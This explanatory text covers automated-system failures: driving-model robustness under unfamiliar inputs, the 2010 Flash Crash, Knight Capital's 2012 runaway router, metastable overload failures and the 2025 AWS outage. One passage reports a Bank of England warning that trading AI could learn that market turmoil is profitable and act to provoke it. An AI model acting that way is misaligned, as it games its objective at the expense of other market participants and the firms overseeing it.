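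The researchers then retrained one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting poses. The same automated process generated both the new demonstrations and the test's variations, so these gains are little evidence of how the model would handle changes that nobody thought to include.

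These percentages are not accident rates, because the researchers chose scenes likely to cause trouble. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer directly to real roads. Simulated robots may be a better guide to real ones, at least for ranking the dangers. *Colosseum V2* (2026) compared the two on five tasks and found that simulation reproduced the overall trends but not the exact success rates. A success rate may also hide how much a changed input alters a robot's movements, according to *Is Success All You Need?* (2026).

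### Detecting unfamiliar input

Since a learned system does not reject strange inputs by itself, engineers can add a detector that estimates how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm above some threshold. Several methods are common:

- The detector checks whether the system's top label has a low percentage. This is cheap, but it misses the confident errors described above.
- It compares the system's internal description of the input, a long list of numbers, with those of the training examples and measures the distance to the nearest ones.
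- It runs several separately trained models and looks for disagreement, which fails when they share the same mistake.
- It tries to reconstruct the input from a compressed version. A program that has practised only on ordinary scenes tends to do this badly for strange ones.

The miss rate of such detectors depends on the threshold and on which unfamiliar inputs the testers chose. A lower threshold catches more strange inputs but also raises more false alarms. This trade-off is severe because real cases are rare. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles and 300 of them are unusual, which is close to Waymo's 0.03%. The detection rates below are hypothetical.

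| Detector setting | Unusual miles caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% of ordinary miles | 285 | 15 | 9,997 | 3% |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 210 | 90 | 1,000 | 17% |

Even the first detector, which sounds good, is wrong in 97 of every 100 alarms. If the car braked hard at every alarm, it would endanger the drivers behind it thousands of times to catch 285 unusual miles. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an essay by a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, cites 758 complaints of sudden unexplained braking in two Tesla models by May 2022. The essay calls the cause a mystery, so the complaints don't measure any detector's performance, but they make it easier to see why Uber wanted a delay.

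A correct alarm also has to lead to a useful response. In Tempe, the label "other" was a crude form of detection because it marked the object as unknown, but the software then treated the object as stationary. Slowing down for an unidentified object close to the car's lane would have been safer, though it would also have caused many unnecessary slowdowns. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a more elaborate design, in which a supervising program monitors an unchanged driving model and proposes a recovery when it detects signs of trouble. Fixed rules determine which of the proposed actions may reach the car's controls.

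### Accidental and deliberate surprises

The arithmetic so far applies only to surprises that happen by chance, not to attacks, because attackers search for inputs that cause failure. A wall painted to look like a road might appear by chance once in billions of miles, but after someone puts one up, every car on that street encounters it.

Crafted inputs can also consist of ordinary things in a dangerous arrangement, such as a car that cuts in at the worst moment. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) cites a benchmark in which deliberately difficult but physically plausible traffic raised the collision rates of leading driving models by up to 26 times. A detector trained to notice unusual objects may not flag such a scene, and an attacker who can test the detector can also search for inputs that get past it.

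The same search is useful for defence. *Model-Aware Generation* builds a simplified copy of a driving model, searches for traffic that makes the copy fail, and uses those scenes to retrain the original. However, this method finds only the kinds of trouble its search can produce.

### Do larger models shrink the tail?

Some researchers expect broad training to solve much of the problem. A model trained on huge amounts of text, images and recordings may recognize a sofa even if no sofa appears in its driving data. Tests on real robots give this some support. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), π0, a model trained on varied data, had a success rate of about 72% across four household tasks and lost 14 percentage points with unfamiliar objects. ACT, a narrower model, lost more than 42 points, or 88% of its original success rate. For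 driving, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) found that models that reason in words before acting did better in rare scenes than standard ones, but most average scores were still in a range that corresponds to ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed.

But broad training does not guarantee robustness. Two other broadly trained models in the household tests, OpenVLA and RDT-1B, succeeded only about 13% of the time even with familiar objects. π0, the best of that group, is the model whose success rate fell to 6.6% in simulation when the arm started in a different pose. In *Fail2Drive*, SimLingo, which builds on a model trained on images and language, lost 30.6% of its success rate, more than the average. Orion, which also contains a language model, lost only 11.5%, but it had completed just 52% of the ordinary routes.

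The opposing view is that larger models move the errors to places that are harder to predict. In *Colosseum V2*, for example, rewording an instruction without changing its meaning cut the success rate of π0.5, a successor to π0, by 63.6% on two-armed tasks. ACT's results hardly changed, probably because it ignores the instruction. A model that uses language can do more, but it can also fail because of how someone phrases a request. The essay in IEEE Spectrum argues more generally that it is extremely hard to foresee how learned systems will fail, because nobody can model every possibility. It mentions a driverless car that hit a long articulated bus because its model had assumed normal dimensions and rejected correct lidar data.

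Both views can be right, because broad training could reduce the number of errors while making it harder to predict where the rest will occur. There is reasonably good evidence that it reduces errors with unfamiliar objects, but only weak evidence that it does so in unfamiliar situations that call for a different action, such as stopping and waiting. The claim that the remaining errors are harder to predict rests mostly on individual examples, and none of these studies tested it directly.

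Less predictable errors are harder to guard against, which can reduce the benefit of having fewer of them. Companies manage known weaknesses by restricting a system's operating domain, the conditions in which it may run. Uber, for instance, did not allow its test cars to drive themselves in heavy rain or snow. A company cannot write such a rule for a weakness it has not discovered, and the fewer failures a model has in testing, the longer such a weakness is likely to stay hidden.

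## What happened in the 2010 Flash Crash?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour, though no news could explain either move. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. It had lost about 600 of those points in five minutes. Automated trading played a large part, but researchers still disagree about what triggered the fall and why it was so large.

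### Futures, fast traders and arbitrage

The steepest fall at first was in the E-mini, a futures contract that trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Each contract is worth $50 times the level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, which came to a little over $50,000 at the time. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, so that if the market falls, the gain on the contracts offsets the loss on the shares.

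Buyers and sellers post their offers in an order book. Someone who wants to sell immediately has to accept the best offer to buy, then the next best, and so on. When few offers to buy remain, even a modest sale can push the price down a long way.

High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell very rapidly, and they seldom hold large positions for long. *The Flash Crash*, a paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it. It classes 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. Those 16 accounted for about 34% of the volume on the three earlier days.

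Arbitrage means buying something at one price and selling its equivalent at a higher one. SPY, a fund whose shares trade on stock exchanges, tracks the same index as the E-mini. If E-minis become cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell SPY, which brings the two prices back together. These trades also soon spread heavy selling in Chicago to the stock market.

### The afternoon of 6 May

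The main official account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), on which staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), spent almost five months. Markets were already nervous about Greek government debt that day. By 2:40 pm Eastern time, the S&P 500 was down 4.35%, according to slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) prepared in May 2010.

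At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, had started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program begins to sell |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3% in four minutes |
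| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to rise |
| 2:49 | Accenture, a consulting company, trades at one cent a share |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop |

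High-frequency traders were among the first to buy what the program sold, but they did not want to keep it. They began passing contracts rapidly among themselves, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they accounted for about half of all trading. This made volume very high even though hardly anyone wanted to hold the contracts. The remaining offers to buy were less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

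The pause came from an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic. It halts trading when waiting orders would move the price too far at once, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. For five seconds, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new price, as at the start of a trading day.

A second crisis followed in individual shares while the E-mini was recovering. Many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading when prices moved sharply, and some firms then withdrew from the market. Sell orders kept arriving, including stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a price falls to a set level. With no better bids left, some of these orders reached "stub quotes", placeholder offers to buy at prices such as one cent, which trading firms had never expected anyone to accept.

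Accenture's shares went from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple's shares briefly traded at almost $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from the 2:40 prices.

### How a volume target can feed on itself

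Traders often tie their sales to volume because a busy market can usually absorb more selling. But on 6 May, much of the volume came from traders reselling what they had just bought. According to the blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), the first sales raised the volume, which prompted the program to sell faster. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes its input.

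A simplified example shows when such a loop gets out of control. Suppose other investors trade V0 contracts a minute whatever the program does, and each contract the program sells sets off k further trades as buyers pass it on. If V is the volume in one minute, the volume in the next is:

V_next = V0 + 0.09(1 + k)V

The 1 stands for the program's own sale and k for the trades that follow from it. If 0.09(1 + k) is below 1, each round adds less than the one before, and volume settles at V0 ÷ (1 − 0.09(1 + k)). If it is above 1, each round adds more, and volume grows without limit. The threshold is k = 1 ÷ 0.09 − 1, or about 10.

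The table assumes that V0 is 6,000, close to the average on the three days before the crash. The values of k are invented.

| Further trades per contract sold (k) | Volume in minute 5 | Volume in minute 10 | Volume settles at | Minute in which the program finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,600 | 6,600 | 6,600 | 127 |
| 4 | 10,800 | 10,900 | 10,900 | 78 |
| 9 | 28,100 | 41,200 | 60,000 | 23 |
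| 12 | 55,200 | 163,200 | No limit | 12 |

Even below the dividing line, the loop can shorten a two-hour sale to less than half an hour. Above the line, the growth stops only when the program runs out of contracts to sell.

The actual sale took about 20 minutes, according to the CME, but k wasn't necessarily close to 9, because the market was already much busier than usual and other investors were selling for their own reasons. k would also change from second to second. The example still explains why the lack of a time limit mattered. The program's owner had chosen a share of the volume, so the speed of the sale depended on how other traders behaved.

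### Did one large order start it?

Regulators attributed the crash to a combination of a nervous market, a shortage of buyers and one very large, very fast sale. Their explanation accounts well for the timing and for why the trouble appeared in the E-mini before it reached individual shares. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, reached a similar conclusion from a complete record of E-mini orders, including those that never led to a trade. They also built a simulation in which a large sale under such conditions could cause a crash without any news. The simulation shows that the explanation is possible, but other explanations might fit the same data.

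The CME objected within a day of the regulators' report. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume, and that the program sold more than half of them while the price was rising. The program accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline.

The program could have followed its 9% target and still made less than 5% of the sales in those minutes, because it based its sales on the previous minute's volume. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume would be only 4.5% of the new. The low share is therefore not strong evidence against the regulators' account. The order may have set off some of the selling by others, but its own sales were too small a share to account directly for the whole drop.

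Researchers also disagree about how the program sold. Nanex, a company that sells market data, says the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would push the price down less directly than accepting buyers' bids. Menkveld and Yueshen, two finance researchers who obtained the seller's own records, found that about half of its orders did accept buyers' bids. Their evidence is stronger because they could check the orders themselves.

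A comparison with other crashes suggests that the speed of selling mattered. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012) used a general model of trading to predict how far prices should have fallen in five crashes, given the amounts sold. Prices fell more than predicted in 2010 and in a brief crash in 1987. They fell less than predicted in 1929, which the researchers suggest was partly because the selling was slower. These results fit the view that an order the size of the 2010 one does more damage when a program sells it in minutes, but five crashes from such different periods can't settle the question.

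### Why did so few traders absorb the selling?

A market can absorb a large sale if others are willing to buy. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more E-minis than long-term buyers bought as prices fell, so other traders had to buy the difference. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days studied, and the slower intermediaries, whom the study calls market makers, never held more than 1,500.

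The study found no sign that high-frequency traders panicked. The second-by-second relationship between their holdings and the price was statistically the same during the fall as on the previous three days. That relationship did change for market makers.

High-frequency traders may still have deepened the fall. Just before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, accepting whatever price was available, as the price dropped significantly further. Even on normal days, they tended to take the last offers at a price just before it moved. They made about 34% of all sales at whatever price was available, but 55% of those in the last 100 contracts before a price drop. Selling this quickly does little harm when there are plenty of buyers but can deepen a fall when there are few. Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim that it caused the crash, because prices affect trading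 as much as trading affects prices.

Most of the surplus went to other traders, many of whom were probably arbitrageurs selling shares or SPY at the same time. Those sales protected them, so they could buy more E-minis than the high-frequency traders could. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, argue that this arbitrage broke down, leaving the fund company to rely on buyers in the E-mini market alone, which can be extremely costly.

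Both this account and the regulators', in which arbitrage spread the fall to shares, can be true if arbitrage worked in the early minutes and failed later. Large price gaps between the two markets, which arbitrageurs would normally have closed, support a breakdown. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. A breakdown would better explain why the fall became so deep than why it began.

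Late data may have led some traders to stop trading. According to ForexLive (2010), the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities ran 5 to 20 seconds or more behind for over five minutes, starting at 2:44. These delays cannot have started the steep fall, which had already begun. Aldrich and colleagues found another delay, in reports of SPY trades, which began at about the same time as the crash. When it reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices started to recover almost immediately. Traders might have left because they could not trust the prices and returned once they could. But the heavy trading could equally have caused the delays, and Aldrich and colleagues call their own evidence on this "preliminary and tenuous".

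### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with fraud and market manipulation. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders that the trader intends to cancel. Just before the crash he placed orders to sell about $200 million of E-minis, and he changed or replaced them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The CFTC said he was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between buy and sell orders. He pleaded guilty to one count of fraud and one of spoofing, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

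His plea established that he had broken the law, but whether he caused the crash is much less clear. He placed his orders well above the current price, where they were unlikely to lead to a trade. Aldrich and colleagues found an unusual number of sell orders at those levels in the hour before the crash, which fits the charges. But when they compared such imbalances with later price movements on several days, they found little or no relationship.

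They admit they can't rule out that some trading programs reacted to those distant orders, but they argue that even then, neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen the result. Prosecutors also alleged that he had been manipulating the market since 2009, and no comparable crash had followed. Spoofing might explain why the order book appeared to have so many sellers, but it was at most one of several contributing factors.

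No explanation is generally accepted. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, one of the researchers behind the broken-arbitrage theory wrote that the true cause is still not understood.

### Was it a software failure?

As far as is known, every program involved in the crash on 6 May ran as it was coded. In *Large-scale Complex IT Systems*, Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues (2011) attribute the crash to interactions between systems that different companies owned and managed separately, which created conditions none of the owners had foreseen. They state that software bugs did not cause it. In 2012, by contrast, defective software at the US broker Knight Capital sent out a large number of unintended orders.

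The fund company's program did not break its specification, which was to sell 9% of the volume and ignore the price. Whether it failed to do what its users needed depends on what the company wanted. It roughly met the goal of getting the hedge in place as soon as possible, but if the company wanted a fair price, it did not get one, and the defect was in the instructions. The CME defended the order as legitimate and consistent with normal practice. That may be right, but it also suggests that normal practice was riskier than people had realised.

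The one-cent trades are an easier case because no investor wanted to sell Accenture for a cent. The trading systems accepted a placeholder as a real price, an unexpected input in a valid form. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said human involvement would probably have prevented these trades.

The market as a whole also failed its users for about 20 minutes, because they could not rely on its prices. Nobody had designed it as a whole. Sommerville and colleagues call this kind of arrangement a coalition of systems, in which the members follow common rules for exchanging messages, but each has its own purpose and can change without notice. Nobody could have tested the coalition before using it, and a company that tested its own program thoroughly might have found nothing wrong.

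Calling the crash a software failure is therefore reasonable only in the wider sense. It was a clear case of runaway volume, and none of the main explanations relies on an error copied across machines. Many programs responded to falling prices by selling or withdrawing, but similar rules can produce that result without shared code. Outside researchers could also have missed a defect in some of the programs, because they have no access to the code that trading firms were using. The late quotes from the New York Stock Exchange are the clearest known example of a system that failed to do its own job that afternoon.

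### Price limits and trading halts

The first new rule after the crash was a circuit breaker for individual shares, which US exchanges began testing in June 2010. It halted trading in a share for five minutes if the price rose or fell by more than 10% within five minutes. By 16 June the rule covered all 404 S&P 500 companies listed in New York. That day it triggered its first halt, in shares of the Washington Post Company, apparently because of three erroneous trades.

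That halt exposed a weakness in the design, since the breaker could respond to a bad trade only after it had taken place. When the regulators' report came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that officials should consider limit-up and limit-down rules as well as circuit breakers. Such rules block trades outside a permitted price range. If a share has been trading at $40 and the limit is 5%, for example, nobody can sell it below $38, and an order that would otherwise reach a one-cent stub quote has to wait. US exchanges introduced such a system in 2013, with a trading pause if the price stays at the limit.

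The best-known evidence that halts work is the five-second pause on 6 May. The regulators reported that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause, and the price began to recover soon afterwards. This is plausible, because a pause gives buyers time to notice a low price and check whether their data are correct. However, it is a single case, and nobody knows what would have happened without the pause. A price may recover anyway once it has fallen far below what investors think the asset is worth. The change in how late trades were labelled also came shortly after the pause, so Aldrich and colleagues could not tell which had helped, or whether the pause had made the labelling change possible.

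The pause also applied only to the E-mini. More than three minutes after E-mini trading resumed, Accenture's shares fell to one cent. A halt in one market does not protect another that buyers have already left, and it can cause new problems by removing a price that arbitrageurs need.

The new rules faced a severe test on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, diverged from the value of those shares. The limits did not prevent this. They may have kept some individual prices from becoming more extreme, but limiting each price separately cannot ensure that related prices stay consistent with each other.

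### Later flash crashes

Similar events have occurred in markets with quite different participants and rules:

| Date | Market | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | Sugar futures | The price fell 6% in one second |
| 1 March 2011 | Cocoa futures | The price fell 13% in less than a minute |
| 16 March 2011 | US dollar against the yen | The dollar fell 5% within minutes |
| 15 October 2014 | US government bonds | Prices rose sharply and fell back |
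| 24 August 2015 | US exchange-traded funds | Many prices departed from the value of the funds' holdings |
| 7 October 2016 | British pound | The pound plunged in a flash crash |

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, described the 2016 event as one of a series that was spreading to a broader range of fast electronic markets. But two economists, Gao and Mizrach, found breakdowns in the trading of US shares in every year from 1993 to 2011. These became less common after new trading rules in the 2000s, except during the financial crisis, and 2010 did not have an unusual number. The evidence that automation makes crashes faster is much better than the evidence that it makes them more frequent.

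The program that sold the E-minis in 2010 followed a rule chosen by a person, but trading programs that learn from data could behave in ways their owners did not choose. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of advanced AI in trading could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. It also warned that a program might learn that market turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely. A price limit would stop such a program from trading outside the permitted range, but it would not stop many programs from withdrawing from the market at once, as human-designed ones did in 2010.

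## Why do automated processes run away before people can stop them?

In the Flash Crash, the exchange's computer paused trading faster than any official could have. People are rarely that quick, and the damage from their delay depends on how the process runs away.

### Three mechanisms

In *plain repetition*, a program performs the same action at a steady rate because no instruction stops it, so the harm doubles if a person takes twice as long to react.

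A *feedback loop* can grow much faster than that. If every round of actions is g times as large as the one before, then after n rounds:

x_n = x_0 × g^n

Suppose g is 2, a round takes one second and the process starts with ten actions a second. It performs about 10,000 actions a second after ten seconds and about 10 million after twenty, so doubling the delay in this case makes the rate a thousand times higher.

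In *persistent overload*, a temporary problem leaves a system with more work than it can finish, and the backlog creates further work. This feedback loop continues after the original problem is gone, so fixing that problem does not end the failure.

Each mechanism needs a different remedy. Switching off the source ends plain repetition at once. Ending a feedback loop requires breaking a link in it or bringing g below 1. An overloaded system usually has to receive much less work for a while, often less than it handled comfortably before the overload.

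### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One morning in 2012, it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes simply because an automated process kept repeating. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that settled the regulator's case. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

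Knight's router, SMARS, received large "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The move left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was complete, but this did no harm while nobody used it.

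In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag, or yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed that the server had been missed.

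The first signs came before the market opened. From about 8:01 am, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The reused flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth server, and Power Peg sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

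Technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. This was a natural guess, since the trouble had started when the new code went into use that day. But those servers still had the old Power Peg code, and the flag now activated it there too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 parent orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Knight had made about 19,000 trades for each parent order, at nearly 1,500 a second. It had bought about $3.5 billion more than it sold in 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion more than it bought in the other 74. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight made more than half of all trades.

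### What would an automatic limit have saved?

The average loss was:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

At that rate, a limit that tripped after one minute would have saved about $450 million, or 98% of the loss. The real saving could have been somewhat different, because Knight lost money getting out of positions it had never wanted, and a small position is usually cheaper to get out of than a large one. The rate of trading probably also changed when Power Peg started on the other seven servers.

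Knight's unwanted shares went into an internal account with a $2 million limit on its total position, but no automatic control enforced that limit. Knight built up $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second. At that average rate, it would have passed the limit in less than a second. Enforcing a limit that low might have interrupted ordinary business, because the account also held other kinds of positions. But even a hypothetical $100 million limit, enforced automatically, would have taken effect after about 41 seconds, when the loss would have been roughly $7 million.

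A limit on price would have been less useful. Knight had one, which kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best market price when the order reached SMARS. It did not apply to the 212 orders, because Knight had received them before the market opened, and it would not have stopped a program that traded too often at acceptable prices. The SEC pointed to a more direct check that Knight lacked, which was to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. This could have detected the problem as soon as SMARS sent out more shares than a customer had ordered.

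The US market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, already required controls of this kind. Brokers with direct access to exchanges must have controls that block orders before they go out if they would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, have a clearly wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year.

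Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the company met the rule, but they had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In an earlier accident, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not consider whether other systems could send out bad orders for different reasons.

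Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The company merged with a rival, Getco, in July 2013. The case is good evidence that legally requiring limits does not ensure that companies will put them where failures occur.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Knight's losses stopped growing when its router stopped sending orders. Large computer services often don't recover as soon as the original problem ends. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) gave the name *metastable failure* to cases where a system stays overloaded after the event that caused the overload has passed.

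In this theory, a system can be stable, vulnerable or metastable. A stable system recovers from any temporary overload by itself. A vulnerable system handles its normal work, but a large enough disturbance can push it into the metastable state, where it is busy but completes almost nothing useful.

Companies choose vulnerable systems because these cost less to run. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the same database can support 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, which may then be too slow to refill the cache.

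Overloads most often sustain themselves through retries. A program that gets no answer within a set time usually sends the request again. This works well when the fault is brief and affects few requests, but when the server is slow because it has too much work, each retry adds more.

In this invented example, a server can process 1,000 requests a second, in order of arrival, and normally receives 700. If a user's program gets no answer within two seconds, it sends the request once more without cancelling the original, so the server processes both copies. A surge then brings 2,000 new requests a second for five seconds.

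| Seconds after the surge begins | New requests per second | Retries per second | Queue at end of period | Answers in time per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 to 4 | 2,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 to 5 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 | 0 |
| 5 to 7 | 700 | 2,000 | 10,400 | 0 |
| 7 to 17 | 700 | 700 | 14,400 | 0 |

The surge ends after five seconds, but the server never recovers. From the seventh second, every new request leads to a retry, so 1,400 requests arrive each second and the queue grows by 400. The server works at full speed throughout, but every answer arrives after the user's program has stopped waiting for it.

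Without retries, the queue would reach only 5,000 and then shrink by 300 a second. Requests sent about ten seconds or more after the surge would get answers in time. Even with retries, the server would recover from the same surge in about 80 seconds if normal demand were 450 requests a second, because retries would raise this to 900, still below the server's capacity.

Huang and colleagues give a formula for the load below which a system is certain to recover:

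C_stable = C_norm ÷ (w_L × w_C)

Here C_norm is normal capacity, w_L is the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. In the example, w_C is 1. With one retry, w_L is 2 and the safe load is 500 requests a second. With two retries, the safe load falls to 333, and with unlimited retries there is no safe load. A system above the threshold may still recover from a small disturbance, but the formula no longer guarantees that it will.

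Huang and colleagues also produced such failures in real software. They ran a database on three servers, with client programs that waited three seconds and retried up to four times. They then cut the main server's processing power for a few seconds.

| Normal successful requests per second | Processing power removed | Length of cut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6,200 | 78% | 10 seconds | Recovered |
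| About 6,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Did not recover |
| About 6,200 | 80% | 9 seconds | Recovered |
| About 4,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Recovered |

In the run that failed, attempted requests rose to about 20,000 a second, while successful ones fell by about 90%. The system was still stuck when the researchers ended the run after 500 seconds. No operator could reliably have removed the cause one second sooner. The exact boundary applies only to this small test system, but such a narrow boundary suggests that operators would struggle to judge how close a service is to collapse.

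To find out how often this happens, the researchers read hundreds of public incident reports. They identified 21 metastable failures, some only plausible cases, and added one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. One failure at IBM lasted over three days. These figures don't show how common metastable failures are among all outages, because companies mostly publish reports on severe outages and often omit details.

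At Twitter, the self-sustaining effect was garbage collection, in which a program clears out memory it no longer needs. A test with unusually heavy traffic lengthened the queue, so there was more memory to sort through. Garbage collection then slowed the other work, and the queue grew further. Operators first turned traffic away 35 minutes after the peak, and did so again 23 minutes later. Traffic fell to more than 20% below its pre-peak level, but the share of successful requests kept dropping. The service recovered only after operators restarted it.

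Brooker (2021), an engineer who recommended the paper by Bronson and colleagues, thought it overstated the novelty of its theory because people in control engineering, health care and other fields already knew the pattern. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) argues that the usual approach describes symptoms, such as congestion, without explaining their causes, and so leads to poor remedies. The standard remedy is backoff, the precaution missing from Google's Service Control, but it also delays users. The 2026 paper shows that a server can avoid the failure without this delay by serving original requests before retries. In the example above, the server would then recover about as fast as if nobody had retried. This improves on backoff, but the server must be able to identify which requests are retries.

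The same problem now affects servers that run language models. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a collapse of this kind in which retries kept causing trouble even though the server was notified when a program gave up on a request. It also cites an engineer's test in which retries after eight seconds raised the load by 35%. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes mathematical models and simulators for predicting when a service is vulnerable to such failures.

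### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing services, including a database called DynamoDB and virtual computers called EC2. Late on 19 October 2025, an automated system deleted the network addresses for DynamoDB in northern Virginia. Engineers restored them in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen. The details below come from AWS's own account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

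Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns a name into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly wrote new lists of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put these lists into the directory independently, so that the work could continue if one copy failed. The failure developed in five steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the current one and began to apply it, but met unusually long delays.
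2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer lists, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the newer list with its old one. It had checked the list's age only at the start, and the result was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deleted very old lists. One of these was the list that had just gone into use, so DynamoDB's main entry now had no addresses.
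5. The deletion left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying another list. A person had to repair them.

The automation made one wrong change and then could not undo it, so this part was not a runaway. But programs in the region, including AWS's own, could no longer connect to DynamoDB through its main address, and their attempts to recover caused two further failures.

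The first was EC2, where a management program has to hold a "lease" on each physical server before it can start new virtual computers there. Renewing leases requires DynamoDB, so leases expired across the region during the outage. When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 am Pacific time, the program tried to restore them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, and it fits the definition of a metastable failure because it continued after DynamoDB was working again. Engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting the management machines, which cleared the queues. All leases were back by 5:28.

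The second failure was in the system that spreads traffic among servers. After the leases returned, the backlog delayed network settings for new virtual computers. Automatic health checks tested some of these computers before their settings arrived and wrongly found faults. The checks alternated between passing and failing, so the system repeatedly removed working machines and put them back. These changes slowed the health checks, and the delays led another safeguard to take more capacity out of service. At 9:36 engineers turned off that safeguard, and the working machines returned to service.

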